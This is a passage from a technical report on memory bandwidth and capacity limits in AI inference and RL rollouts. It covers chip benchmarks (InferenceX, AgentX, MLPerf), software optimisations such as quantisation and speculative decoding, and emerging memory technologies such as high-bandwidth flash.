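| *TAILROLL* | Mathematics, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 62% |

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) report the lower figures in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* and attribute them to shorter answers. *TAILROLL* (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters. *SortedRL* (2026) gives a similar figure, 70% of computing resources at 16,000 tokens, and names memory bandwidth as the main constraint. The share also depends on model size, software and the time needed to score an answer, so no single percentage applies to all reinforcement learning.

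Generation takes much less arithmetic than its share of the time suggests. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP if nothing else is counted. If generation takes 70% of the time on the same chips, they perform arithmetic at only a seventh of the rate they reach during the update.

Uneven answer lengths make this worse. *APRIL* (2025) found that more than half of answers ended within a few thousand tokens, while a few ran almost to the maximum, which was 32,768 in one dataset. As the short answers finish, the batch shrinks and the chip uses each weight it reads for fewer tokens. Eventually most GPUs sit idle until the last answer is complete. Extra chips can write more answers at once, but they do little to speed up one long answer. At a B200's limit of 110 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model,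 16,000 tokens take almost two and a half minutes.

Better scheduling recovers some of the lost time. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, *TAILROLL* cut generation time by 34% and total training-step time by 22%. Developers can also start updating the weights while other chips are still generating answers, but some answers then come from an older version of the model, which can make the updates less reliable. Choosing problems more carefully can help too. Gholipour and colleagues point out that in one common method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers get the same score, even though generating them took the full time.

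Reinforcement learning therefore changes which hardware improvements help most. Suppose generation takes 70% of a training step and memory bandwidth limits it, while arithmetic limits the rest. Doubling arithmetic speed would shorten the step by 15%, and doubling memory bandwidth would shorten it by 35%. In large-batch pre-training, faster arithmetic would provide almost all the benefit.

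## What benchmarks on running systems show

Capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If memory limited chips more every year, inference capacity should have grown more slowly than computing capacity. Benchmarks also show larger gains than FLOP/s or memory bandwidth would predict. Throughput depends on memory capacity, on how many chips share a model and on software, all of which have changed along with the chips.

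### Epoch AI's inference index

The 4.6-fold figure comes from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026), which combines data on chip sales with the Inference Performance Index. Li introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). It rates chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP/s. Epoch AI built it because improvements in inference can be much larger than FLOP/s suggests, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The 4.6-fold figure is an estimate of growth in what the chips could do, not a count of the tokens they produced.

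A ranking by 8-bit FLOP/s ties the H200 with the H100 and the B300 with the B200. A measure that includes memory separates them, because the H200 has 43% more bandwidth and 76% more capacity than the H100, and the B300 has about 50% more capacity than the B200.

Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 shows that inference capacity per unit of 8-bit computing rose by a factor of 1.77. The main hardware change in recent sales, the move from the H100 and H200 to Blackwell, suggests why:

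| | H100 | GB300 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,980 | 5,000 | 2.5× |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 8.0 | 2.4× |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 288 | 3.6× |
| NVLink bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 1,800 | 2.0× |
| GPUs joined by NVLink | 8 | 72 | 9.0× |

Memory capacity could be part of the explanation, because it grew 1.44 times as much as FP8 speed, which lets each chip hold more users' caches. The number of GPUs joined by fast links, which grew the most, could also contribute. So could four-bit formats, which halve the bytes a chip reads for each weight and are left out of a count of 8-bit FLOP/s. Faster memory cannot be the explanation, because bandwidth grew slightly less than FP8 speed.

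This doesn't contradict the memory wall, because memory bandwidth grew almost as much as FP8 speed in that generation. Rubin could reverse the pattern, since its FP8 speed grew much more than its bandwidth and its memory capacity stayed the same. As Rubin replaces Blackwell, 8-bit computing capacity may grow faster than inference capacity.

Any single index also depends on an assumed workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the amount of arithmetic agents need relative to memory bandwidth and capacity varies widely with the task and the model's design. For work that is mostly prefill, inference capacity would probably have grown closer to 2.6-fold than 4.6-fold.

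### Why linking more chips helps

Connecting more GPUs of the same type can raise the throughput of each one. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 0.8 terabytes at four bits each. That is 100 gigabytes per GPU when the parameters are spread over eight B200s, and 11 gigabytes when they are spread over 72.

A B200 can read 8 gigabytes per millisecond. At 50 tokens a second for each user, it has 20 milliseconds per step, enough to read 160 gigabytes. In the eight-GPU server, 100 of those go to weights and 60 are left for users' caches. In the 72-GPU rack, 149 are left. The number of users each GPU can serve is proportional to what remains:

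| Tokens per second, each user | Cache read per GPU, 8 GPUs (GB) | Cache read per GPU, 72 GPUs (GB) | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80 | 169 | 2.1× |
| 50 | 60 | 149 | 2.5× |
| 75 | 7 | 96 | 14× |
| 100 | 0 | 69 | No limit |

Memory capacity, at 180 gigabytes per GPU, sets the limit in the top row, and bandwidth sets it in the others. The calculation assumes that each batch uses every expert and that exchanging data between GPUs takes no time. With few users, a batch uses only some of the experts, so an eight-GPU server can run faster than 80 tokens a second.

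The gain depends heavily on speed because, at high speeds, the smaller server has time only to read weights. A company can therefore make its new system look better by comparing the two at a speed at which the old one barely works.

### How the benchmarks work

InferenceX, an open benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, measures how much throughput each chip loses as users get faster service. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's throughput to about a thirtieth, from 5,900 to 200 tokens a second.

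The older InferenceX tests send separate requests of fixed length, for example 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. AgentX, which SemiAnalysis launched in August 2026, replays recorded sessions of coding agents. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that the replay keeps the length of each request, the pauses between turns and the way agents start sub-agents, but replaces the private text with synthetic text. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes.

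The median AgentX request has 140,000 tokens of input. With perfect caching, a server could reuse a median of 99.2% of the input, so a typical request would add only about 1,100 new tokens. The workload therefore tests how well a system stores and reuses caches far more than it tests prefill.

MLPerf, the industry's standard suite of AI hardware benchmarks, relies on companies to submit results for their own systems. *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS* (Hart, 2026) reports that version 6.1 of MLPerf's inference tests, released on September 16, 2026, added tests of agents and of systems that look up documents before answering. Results from MLPerf Endpoints, a newer set of tests, were published in November.

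SemiAnalysis objects that companies often enter software written specially for a benchmark. Its own tests mostly use the public software and settings that customers use, and it publishes the logs of every run. But vendors influence InferenceX too. NVIDIA maintains the program that sends AgentX's requests, and NVIDIA and AMD engineers contributed to its launch. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) count more than 70 benchmark-guided changes to open-source inference software, and they expect most of these to help real users too.

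### Gains between generations

Measured gains between chip generations range from 1.4-fold to about 100-fold. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* reports the smallest, from version 5.1 of MLPerf's inference tests in September 2025. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports the largest, according to a summary on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* compares the performance per dollar of the H100 and B300. NVIDIA has published two different gains per watt for Rubin, in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) and *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026).

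The last three columns show how much the specifications improved, with each chip in its fastest format:

| Comparison | Measured gain | Peak FLOP/s | Bandwidth | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 to GB300 racks, MLPerf v5.1 | Up to 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.0× | 1.5× |
| H100 to B300 on AgentX, per dollar | 12× | 4.2× | 1.5× | 2.1× |
| H100 servers to Blackwell racks, InferenceX v2 | Up to about 100× | 7.6× | 2.4× | 3.6× |
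| Blackwell Ultra to Rubin racks, MLPerf Endpoints, per watt | Over 10× | 1.4× | 1.5× | 0.6× |
| Blackwell Ultra to Rubin racks, NVIDIA's own test, per watt | Up to 30× | 1.4× | 1.5× | 0.6× |

The per-dollar specifications use Epoch AI's estimated prices for the H100 and GB300, while SemiAnalysis has its own cost model. The per-watt specifications use the ratings in MUFG's chart. The InferenceX v2 row uses the GB300's specifications.

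In the first comparison, which used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, throughput rose with FLOP/s. Memory bandwidth did not change, so it cannot explain the gain, but the benchmark cannot separate the effect of higher FP4 speed from that of larger memory capacity.

The 12-fold gain per dollar from the H100 to the B300 exceeds the improvement in every specification. SemiAnalysis points out that the number format changed along with the chip, from FP8 on the H100 to FP4 on the B300. The combination is so effective because it leaves much more memory for caches. In FP8, Qwen3.5's 397 billion parameters take up 397 of the 640 gigabytes on eight H100s, leaving 243 for caches. In FP4, they take up only about 223 gigabytes, including scale factors. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 268 usable gigabytes on a B300, so eight of them have about 1,920 left, almost eight times as much.

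The 100-fold gain occurred at a high speed per user, where a small server spends most of its time reading weights. In the same comparison, tokens per dollar rose 9.7-fold to 65-fold, depending on speed. SemiWiki adds that the rack's advantage shrinks again at very high speeds, because batches are then so small that the work fits on a single eight-GPU server and 72 linked GPUs add little.

Rubin's gains per watt are also far larger than its specifications suggest. MUFG's power rating for the chip is uncertain, but even if Rubin drew no more power than a B300, its FP4 speed per watt would be only about 2.3 times the B300's, and its bandwidth per watt about 2.4 times. In MLPerf's training tests, where the memory limit matters less, NVIDIA puts Rubin's gain at up to 2×, close to what the specifications imply.

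The 30-fold and 10-fold results don't necessarily conflict, because a maximum gain depends on the workload and the speed per user. For example, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* reports that none of the B200s, B300s or GB300 rack could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX at 200 tokens a second per user. Any new system that reached that speed would show an infinite gain over them. The relevant figure for a buyer is therefore the gain at the speed they plan to offer.

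Power figures also depend on which components are measured. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models and hardware, measures only the power that accelerators and their HBM draw under load, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. This measurement is more realistic than a power rating but leaves out host processors, networking and cooling.

### The same model under two workloads

The best chip for a model can change with the workload. The table compares the cost per token of running DeepSeek V4 Pro in FP4 with the cost on B200s. The figures for short requests come from the same SemiAnalysis page, and those for agents from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*:

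| System | 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, at 200 tokens a second per user | AgentX, at 50 tokens a second per user |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 34% cheaper | 47% more expensive |
| GB300 rack | About the same | 54% more expensive |
| GB200 rack | 175% more expensive | – |
| AMD MI355X | Could not reach this speed | 138% more expensive |

For short requests, the B300 produced about 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, the same ratio as their FP4 speeds. For agents, it produced only about two-thirds as many. One would expect the opposite from its specifications, because it has more memory for long caches and at least as much bandwidth.

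Software is a likely reason, since the B200 ran the inference program vLLM in the AgentX test and the B300 ran a rival, SGLang. The GB300 rack also did worse than the simple calculation for 72 linked GPUs predicts, possibly because the software for spreading agents' requests over a rack is still immature. A poorly tuned GB300 would also make Rubin's gain over it look larger.

Memory capacity still matters when software is good enough to use it. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that the older H200 was competitive with the B200 per dollar when it served few agents at once. With more agents, the H200 ran out of HBM and had to move caches to the host computer's memory, which made users wait unreasonably long. SemiAnalysis also reports that AMD's MI355X, which has 1.5 times as much HBM as the B200, fell behind at high throughput because AMD had not yet optimised the software for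 dividing the work among chips.

### When delays are the limit

Faster memory does little for a single user if the chip is idle between operations most of the time. GLM-5, an open-weight model, reads about 21 gigabytes per token in FP4. Eight B200 GPUs have a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, enough for about 3,000 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis reports that GPUs fall far short of that rate.

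The gap comes mainly from starting and coordinating thousands of small GPU programs for each token. These programs also pass their results through HBM. Memory bandwidth per GPU has grown two- to threefold each generation, but the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved. The roofline formula leaves out this delay, so it fails at very high speeds.

TileRT, a new inference program, avoids many of these delays by turning the whole model into one GPU program that keeps running. It also assigns different jobs to different parts of the chip, so that some fetch data while others calculate. The table shows the fastest speeds for a single user in FP8, in tokens a second:

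| Tokens in / out | Ordinary software | TileRT on eight B200s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 / 1,000 | 114 | 340 | 3.0× |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 136 | 494 | 3.6× |

In FP8, the model reads 42 gigabytes per token, so the memory bandwidth of eight B200s would allow about 1,520 tokens a second. TileRT's 494 is about a third of that limit, and the ordinary software's 136 is 9%. Speculative decoding would make the share of bandwidth actually used lower than these figures, because it produces several tokens for each read. TileRT uses only about 0.1% of the arithmetic units' capacity.

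This speed is expensive because TileRT serves only one user at a time on eight GPUs. When that user gets 340 tokens a second, the system processes 160 tokens a second per GPU, counting input as well as output. A GB300 rack with ordinary software processes about 240 per GPU while giving each user 154. TileRT also supports few models, since its developers have to rework much of the program for each new model design.

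### Separating software from hardware

TileRT's threefold gain is larger than the gain in FP8 speed or bandwidth from the H100 to the B300, and it required no new chip. Other software has produced similar gains. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimisation system tripled DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's peak throughput on B200s compared with vLLM. With more than a hundred simultaneous sessions, each user also got about twice the speed. The result beat every comparable published GB300 system, but doubleAI sells the optimisation software and chose the comparison.

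At a fixed speed per user, a software change can make an even bigger difference to cost. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) describes an InferenceX test of multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which the main model generates the draft tokens itself. At 150 tokens a second per user, multi-token prediction cut the cost on GB300s from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, a factor of 21. Speculative decoding usually only about doubles speed. The cost probably fell by much more because, without multi-token prediction, the system was close to its maximum speed per user and could serve only small batches.

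Comparisons between generations understate progress in hardware if the old chip has had years of tuning and the new one has not, and overstate it if developers have stopped optimising for the old chip. Testing both on the same day with the same software only partly solves this, because the software may suit one chip better than the other. Golden and colleagues instead switched off recent software optimisations on an H100, which raised the time per token by up to 2.14 times. Six months of updates to Groq's software made no significant difference. They conclude that hardware explains most of the gap between the H100 and Groq's chip.

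### Different chips for different batches

Golden and colleagues also compared chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and four other companies. They first modelled how Llama 3.1 70B would run on them with a 128,000-token context, to find the chips with the best combinations of speed and energy per token. The Cerebras CS-3 did best for small batches, and it stayed competitive up to larger batch sizes in decode than in prefill. At large batch sizes, the best choices were the H100, AMD's MI300, Google's TPU v5e and SambaNova's SN-40.

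The batch size at which the ranking changes depends on context length and model size. For the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the H100 and MI300 were among the best choices, alongside the CS-3, even at a batch size of one. The links between accelerators also affect the ranking, because a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B needs from 2 to 576 accelerators, depending on the type. Groq's chips were among the best for decode when communication delays were ignored, but fell behind when they were included.

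These rankings come from calculations, because the physical systems could not all run the same models and batch sizes. Golden and colleagues did time a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with small batches. The table compares each accelerator with an H100:

| Accelerator | Peak FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth | Speed for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 | 63× | 6,300× | 4.4× |
| Groq | 0.09× | 24× | 3.3× |
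| SambaNova SN-40 | 0.3× | 0.6× | 2.1× |

Bandwidth clearly helps, since Groq's chip beats the H100 with less than a tenth of its arithmetic speed. But the CS-3 has about 260 times the bandwidth of Groq's chip and is only 1.3 times as fast, and SambaNova's chip is twice as fast as the H100 with less bandwidth and less arithmetic speed. This is partly because the first two columns describe a single accelerator, while the Groq and SambaNova services tested probably ran on many. One Groq chip holds only 0.23 gigabytes, so a 16-bit version of this model needs at least 70 chips.

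The fastest chip may not be the cheapest to run. The CS-3 draws so much power when idle that it has to be busy about 34% of the time to match the energy per token of 32 H100s. Software can also rule out a chip. Getting a Llama model to run on nine racks of Groq hardware took about a year and a half, and only versions prepared by Groq's engineers worked. The study also leaves out some newer chips, as it covers an early TPU and the first generation of Intel's Gaudi but no Blackwell GPU.

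SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) gives the first independent results for Google's TPU v7. In those results, as reported in *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), the TPU delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5, with all three chips running in FP8 and handling single requests. Using the same format makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves out Blackwell's FP4 hardware, which is two to three times as fast.

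SemiAnalysis calls a comparison between the TPUs and the GB300 rack "apples to bananas" because the rack ran prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, while the TPUs ran both together. Someone choosing a chip might still reasonably compare the best available version of each system. But estimating progress in chips requires keeping the number format, the software and the number of linked chips the same, which few published benchmarks do.

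## Simulations and prototypes of ways to relieve the memory limit

Changes to software and model design have done the most to relieve the memory limit so far, and AI companies already use them. New kinds of memory could do more, but most of the evidence for them comes from simulations. Decode speed depends on how many bytes each step reads, how many steps each token takes, how fast memory delivers bytes and how many bytes it holds. Each method changes at least one of these, except separate serving, which lets a provider choose different chips for each phase:

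| Method | What it changes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number (quantisation) | Bytes per step, capacity needed | In use |
| Attention that shares, compresses or skips keys and values | Bytes per step, often capacity needed | In use |
| Speculative decoding | Steps per token | In use |
| Separate machines for prefill and decode | Choice of chip for each phase | In use |
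| Weights in on-chip memory | Bandwidth | On sale |
| Processing in or near memory, 3D stacking | Bandwidth | Early chips, simulations for large models |
| Reading the host's memory directly | Capacity | Prototype software on existing GPUs |
| High-bandwidth flash | Capacity | Simulations, samples planned for 2027 |

### Fewer bytes per step

Quantisation both cuts the bytes a chip reads and frees memory. Weights are easier to quantise because a developer can round them once, before anyone uses the model. Patel and Singh describe two common methods. GPTQ rounds weights to three or four bits and compensates for the errors, which takes a few GPU-hours for a model with 175 billion parameters. AWQ protects the small share of weights that multiply the largest activations from rounding error.

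Activations are harder to round. In models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters, a few positions hold values around 100 times as large as the rest. An 8-bit format that covers these outliers has too few steps to tell ordinary values apart. Developers either keep the outliers in a more precise format or rescale the matrices to shift some of the spread into the weights.

The benefit depends on what fills the memory. The table returns to the 70-billion-parameter model on one B200, where each user has 100,000 tokens of context. It counts four-bit numbers as 4.5 bits, to include scale factors:

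| Weights | KV cache | Users that fit | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 8 bits | 6 | 274 |
| 4 bits | 8 bits | 8 | 361 |
| 8 bits | 4 bits | 11 | 494 |
| 4 bits | 4 bits | 15 | 650 |

Shrinking the caches helps more than shrinking the weights, because at this length the caches take up more of the memory. Shrinking either reduces accuracy, though NVIDIA reports that the loss from its own FP4 format is often less than about 1%. A four-bit cache needs separate tests, because its rounding errors affect every later token computed from it.

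Model designers can shrink the cache before any rounding by having attention heads share keys and values. In the original design, each head stores its own. If all heads share one set, the cache shrinks by a factor equal to the number of heads, but quality suffers. Most open-weight models now use a compromise in which small groups of heads share a set. Patel and Singh calculate that at 16 bits and about 128,000 tokens, the cache takes 68.7 gigabytes for Llama 2 7B, whose heads don't share, and 17.2 gigabytes for the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, whose heads share in groups of four.

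DeepSeek's models go further and store one compressed list of numbers instead of separate keys and values. This cuts the cache to roughly a tenth of the unshared size, with comparable or better quality, but requires extra arithmetic.

Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache a model reads, but not how much it stores. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, keeps the cache for every earlier token, but a small scoring step picks out the tokens that matter and attention reads the cache only for those. The scoring step still has to read a short index entry for every token. Because such a model reads only a small part of its cache at each step, it could keep much of the cache in larger, slower memory.

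### Fewer steps per token

Speculative decoding usually makes text generation about twice as fast for a user. Like a larger batch, it uses each weight read from memory for several tokens. Because the guessed tokens all belong to the same user, it also uses each read of that user's cache for several tokens, which a larger batch cannot do.

Speculative decoding requires extra arithmetic. If an 8-billion-parameter model guesses four tokens per round for a 70-billion-parameter model, which accepts each guess with a probability of 80%, every token takes at least 50% more arithmetic. This adds almost no time for users with long contexts, because the arithmetic units are mostly idle, but it slows down large batches of short requests.

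### On-chip memory and split serving

Providers that run prefill and decode on separate machines have to send every finished cache across the network. *FlashAccel* (2026) estimates that each prefill GPU in a large service writes 22.7 terabytes of cache a day. That averages 0.26 gigabytes per second, less than 1% of what a 400-gigabit link can carry. The delay before a user with a long prompt gets the first token is a bigger problem than the total traffic.

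Because prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth, NVIDIA now sells different chips for the two phases. In December 2025 it agreed to license technology from Groq, whose chips keep the model's weights in on-chip memory, for $20 billion. 凤凰网's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026) reports that the resulting Groq 3 LPX rack entered full production in August 2026. Rubin GPUs process the prompt and the Groq chips generate the answer. According to CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026), the rack ran Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, at 3,400 tokens a second with 100,000 tokens of context, four times as fast as rival platforms. NVIDIA publicised the result, but Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark.

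Bandwidth alone probably doesn't explain that speed. Reading 31 billion 8-bit weights 3,400 times a second requires 105 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack together have 13 times that much. At such speeds, GPUs spend most of their time starting programs and exchanging results, so shorter delays must account for much of the advantage.

On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon per byte, so each chip holds little. A Groq 3 chip has 500 megabytes and a rack of 256 has 128 gigabytes, less than half as much as one B300. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip has 44 gigabytes. The next table counts the chips needed for the weights alone:

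| Model | Weights (GB) | Groq 3 chips | Cerebras wafers | B300 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, 8 bits | 31 | 62 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B, 8 bits | 70 | 140 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 4 bits | 800 | 1,600 (seven racks) | 19 | 3 |

The cache for a single Llama 3 70B user with 100,000 tokens of context would fill another 33 Groq chips. Ma and Patterson note that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory of Groq and Cerebras hardware, so both companies had to add external DRAM. NVIDIA says its Groq chips and GPUs work together on each step, so some of the data may stay in the GPUs' memory.

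Sales in 2026 suggest that these chips serve customers who will pay extra for speed. OpenAI's "Ultrafast" mode, advertised at 750 tokens a second, runs on Cerebras hardware. 凤凰网 quotes an NVIDIA manager who said that cloud companies can charge more for fast tokens and that the Groq chips are not meant to replace GPUs. Jensen Huang plans to give the Groq chips about a quarter of the data-centre space intended for coding.

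Cerebras is growing quickly from a small base. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $211 million, up 55% from a year earlier. Revenue from cloud and other services rose 265% while hardware sales fell 29%, so customers increasingly rent access to the company's machines instead of buying them. Cerebras expects core revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026, about 0.5% of 2025 spending on the AI chips in Epoch AI's data. An agreement with Microsoft could add revenue from early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

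Fast tokens also seem expensive to supply. Cerebras's gross margin was 20%, below the 35.7% analysts had expected (第一财经, *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估*, 2026). NVIDIA's gross margin is about 73%. An accounting charge for customers' share warrants lowered Cerebras's reported revenue by $36 million, so its underlying margin may be higher.

### Moving arithmetic closer to memory

Designers can also raise bandwidth by shortening the path between memory and arithmetic. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing in memory, which adds small processors to the memory dies, from processing near memory, which puts the processors on a separate die close by:

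| | In memory | Near memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per watt, relative to standard memory | 5–10× | 2–5× |
| Data each piece can contain | 32–64 megabytes | 16–32 gigabytes |
| Pieces needed for 70 gigabytes of weights | 1,100–2,200 | 3–5 |

For data centres, Ma and Patterson prefer processing near memory to processing on the memory die, despite its lower bandwidth, because programmers would struggle to split a language model across processors on the dies. They would have to divide it into more than a thousand pieces that rarely need to exchange data. Processors on a memory die also take space from the memory, run slowly because factories optimise those dies for storage, and must give off very little heat.

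3D stacking is a form of processing near memory. Vertical wires connect a compute die to the memory above or below it, so bandwidth no longer depends on the length of the processor's edge. The simplest version adds arithmetic to the base die that every HBM stack already has. This cuts power by a factor of two to three but leaves bandwidth unchanged. Custom designs can also raise bandwidth by adding more vertical wires. A stack is harder to cool because it has less surface for the same amount of circuitry, so Ma and Patterson suggest running the compute die at a low speed and voltage, since decode needs little arithmetic.

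Speeding up one part of decoding can have little effect on the total time. Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *HBF Sucks?*, simulated an attention engine on the HBM base die for a DeepSeek model running on eight H100s, assuming the engine needed no extra chip area or power. It cut attention time during decode by 43%, but median decode time changed by only 0.4% compared with a similar engine that gave no benefit on average, because the experts, queues and communication between chips took as long as before.

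More ambitious proposals report much larger gains. *ThAME* (Dhingra, Pal and colleagues, 2026) combines stacked DRAM for attention with a new kind of permanent memory for experts, and puts processors under both. It reports up to 15.7 times the speed and up to 9.8 times the energy efficiency of other accelerator designs. Nobody has built this machine, so these figures show what engineers might aim for more than what AI developers will be able to buy.

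### Borrowing the host's memory

When a model or its caches overflow into the host computer's memory, most software copies the data back into HBM before using it, which takes up HBM's space and bandwidth. In *DAK*, Lin, Guo and Lin (2026) changed the GPU's programs to read the host's memory directly. They measured up to three times the throughput of systems that copy the data on a GH200, which has a fast link between GPU and host, and up to 1.8 times on a GPU with an ordinary connection.

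These are measurements on real hardware, but they compare two ways of handling a shortage of HBM. In one example, a 70-billion-parameter model and its caches need 160 gigabytes, and the GPU has 96 gigabytes of HBM. Reading the other 64 gigabytes over the GH200's link takes 142 milliseconds per step, about five times as long as reading everything in HBM. The method suits a company that wants to run a large model on few GPUs and can accept slow answers.

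### High-bandwidth flash

Flash is the memory in phones and solid-state drives (SSDs). High-bandwidth flash stacks flash dies as HBM stacks DRAM dies and places them close to the processor. Ma and Patterson give approximate figures for one stack of each:

| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 gigabytes | 48 gigabytes |
| Read bandwidth | 1.6 terabytes per second | 1.6 terabytes per second |
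| Power | Under 80 watts | 40 watts |
| Delay before data arrives | Thousands of nanoseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Rewriting | Wears it out | Hardly any limit |

Reading a whole flash stack at full speed takes 313 milliseconds, compared with 29 for an HBM4 stack. A service that gives each user more than about three tokens a second therefore can't read all of its flash at every step. Flash suits data that a model must keep but seldom reads, such as rarely used experts or the caches of users who have paused.

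No data centre has High Bandwidth Flash (HBF) yet. SK Hynix and Sandisk published the first specification in August 2026, with speeds from about 0.4 to 3.0 terabytes per second per stack, according to TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash*. Sandisk finished designing its first die that month and plans to release samples in 2027, as ServerNews' *Sandisk спроектировала первый кристалл HBF и готовит выпуск образцов в 2027 году* (2026) reports. Li and colleagues cite a roadmap from the Korean university KAIST that puts the first GPUs with HBF in 2028 and packages that combine HBF with HBM in 2030.

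**Hiding the delay.** To use a memory's full bandwidth, a chip must have requests in progress for an amount of data equal to the bandwidth times the delay. At 2 terabytes per second and a delay of 20 microseconds, that is 40 megabytes, 20 times as much as for HBM. *SlipStream* (Saxena, Taneja et al., 2026) simulated GPUs that fetch weights from flash only when they need them, and inference ran up to 12.8 times slower than with HBM-like delays. Because a dense model reads its weights in the same order at every step, the paper's design records that order once and requests the data in advance, which recovers 92% of the ideal speed.

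The size of each read causes a separate problem. A GPU multiplies matrices in small tiles, and one row of a tile may occupy only 128 bytes, so a 4,096-byte read can return 32 times as much data as the tile needs. Ju and colleagues found average slowdowns of 1.6 to 6.7 times in simulation. Storing each tile's numbers together and fetching them early brought performance within 10% of an HBM-only system. The two studies share authors and neither tested real flash, but both problems look solvable for weights.

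Li and colleagues replayed two-hour records of real requests through a simulated service that kept old caches on SSDs, then replaced the SSDs with high-bandwidth flash. Responses took 2 to 5.5 times as long on average. Making room for the flash halved each GPU's faster memory, so fewer requests fitted at once and the rest waited in a queue. Making the flash 3.75 times faster shortened responses by less than 1%. From this, Li and colleagues calculated that waiting for flash took up about 1% of response time, which is the most that faster flash could save.

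Yu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving*, obtained much better results by keeping all eight HBM stacks and connecting the flash behind them. They replayed recorded sessions of AI agents, and the table compares their design with HBM alone:

| Model and workload | Time to finish all work | Energy | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, recorded sessions | −52% | −23% | +36% |
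| GLM-5.2, sessions five times as long | −84% | −62% | +87% |
| Qwen3-32B, recorded sessions | −21% | +16% | – |

Flash let the service run larger batches and keep old caches, so it finished its work sooner, although each user's tokens came more slowly. GLM-5.2 gained most because its sparse attention rarely reads the data in flash. Qwen3-32B reads its entire cache for every token, and flash uses more energy per read. When Yu and colleagues replaced four HBM stacks with flash, as in the KAIST roadmap's shared package, Qwen3-32B ran 6% slower than with HBM alone, but GLM-5.2 still finished its recorded sessions 45% sooner. Losing HBM therefore explains only part of the poor result from Li and colleagues, who also deliberately left the SSD software unchanged. Yu and colleagues rewrote the rules for what to store and when to admit requests.

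**How fast the flash must be.** Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, simulated GPUs whose memory was all or nearly all flash. At 1.6 terabytes per second per stack, eight GPUs could handle batches 1.3 to 5.3 times as large as with HBM4 while giving each user at least ten tokens a second. At 0.35 terabytes per second, which they project from existing fast flash, the batches were often smaller than with HBM4 and up to 95% of the flash capacity went unused. The slowest grade in the new specification is barely faster than that. Slow flash therefore can't replace HBM, but it can add to it. In Yu and colleagues' design, cutting flash bandwidth by three-quarters slowed GLM-5.2 by only 1% to 2%, because HBM supplied the data the model read most.

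**Flash wear.** Weights cause little wear on flash because providers write them once and read them many times. Caches cause more. In Li and colleagues' four records, the service wrote 1.1 to 4.9 bytes to flash for each byte it read back, because HBM kept the popular caches and flash got those that few users needed again. Son and colleagues found that storing all caches in flash would usually exceed 100,000 rewrites, the limit for the most durable cells, within three years.

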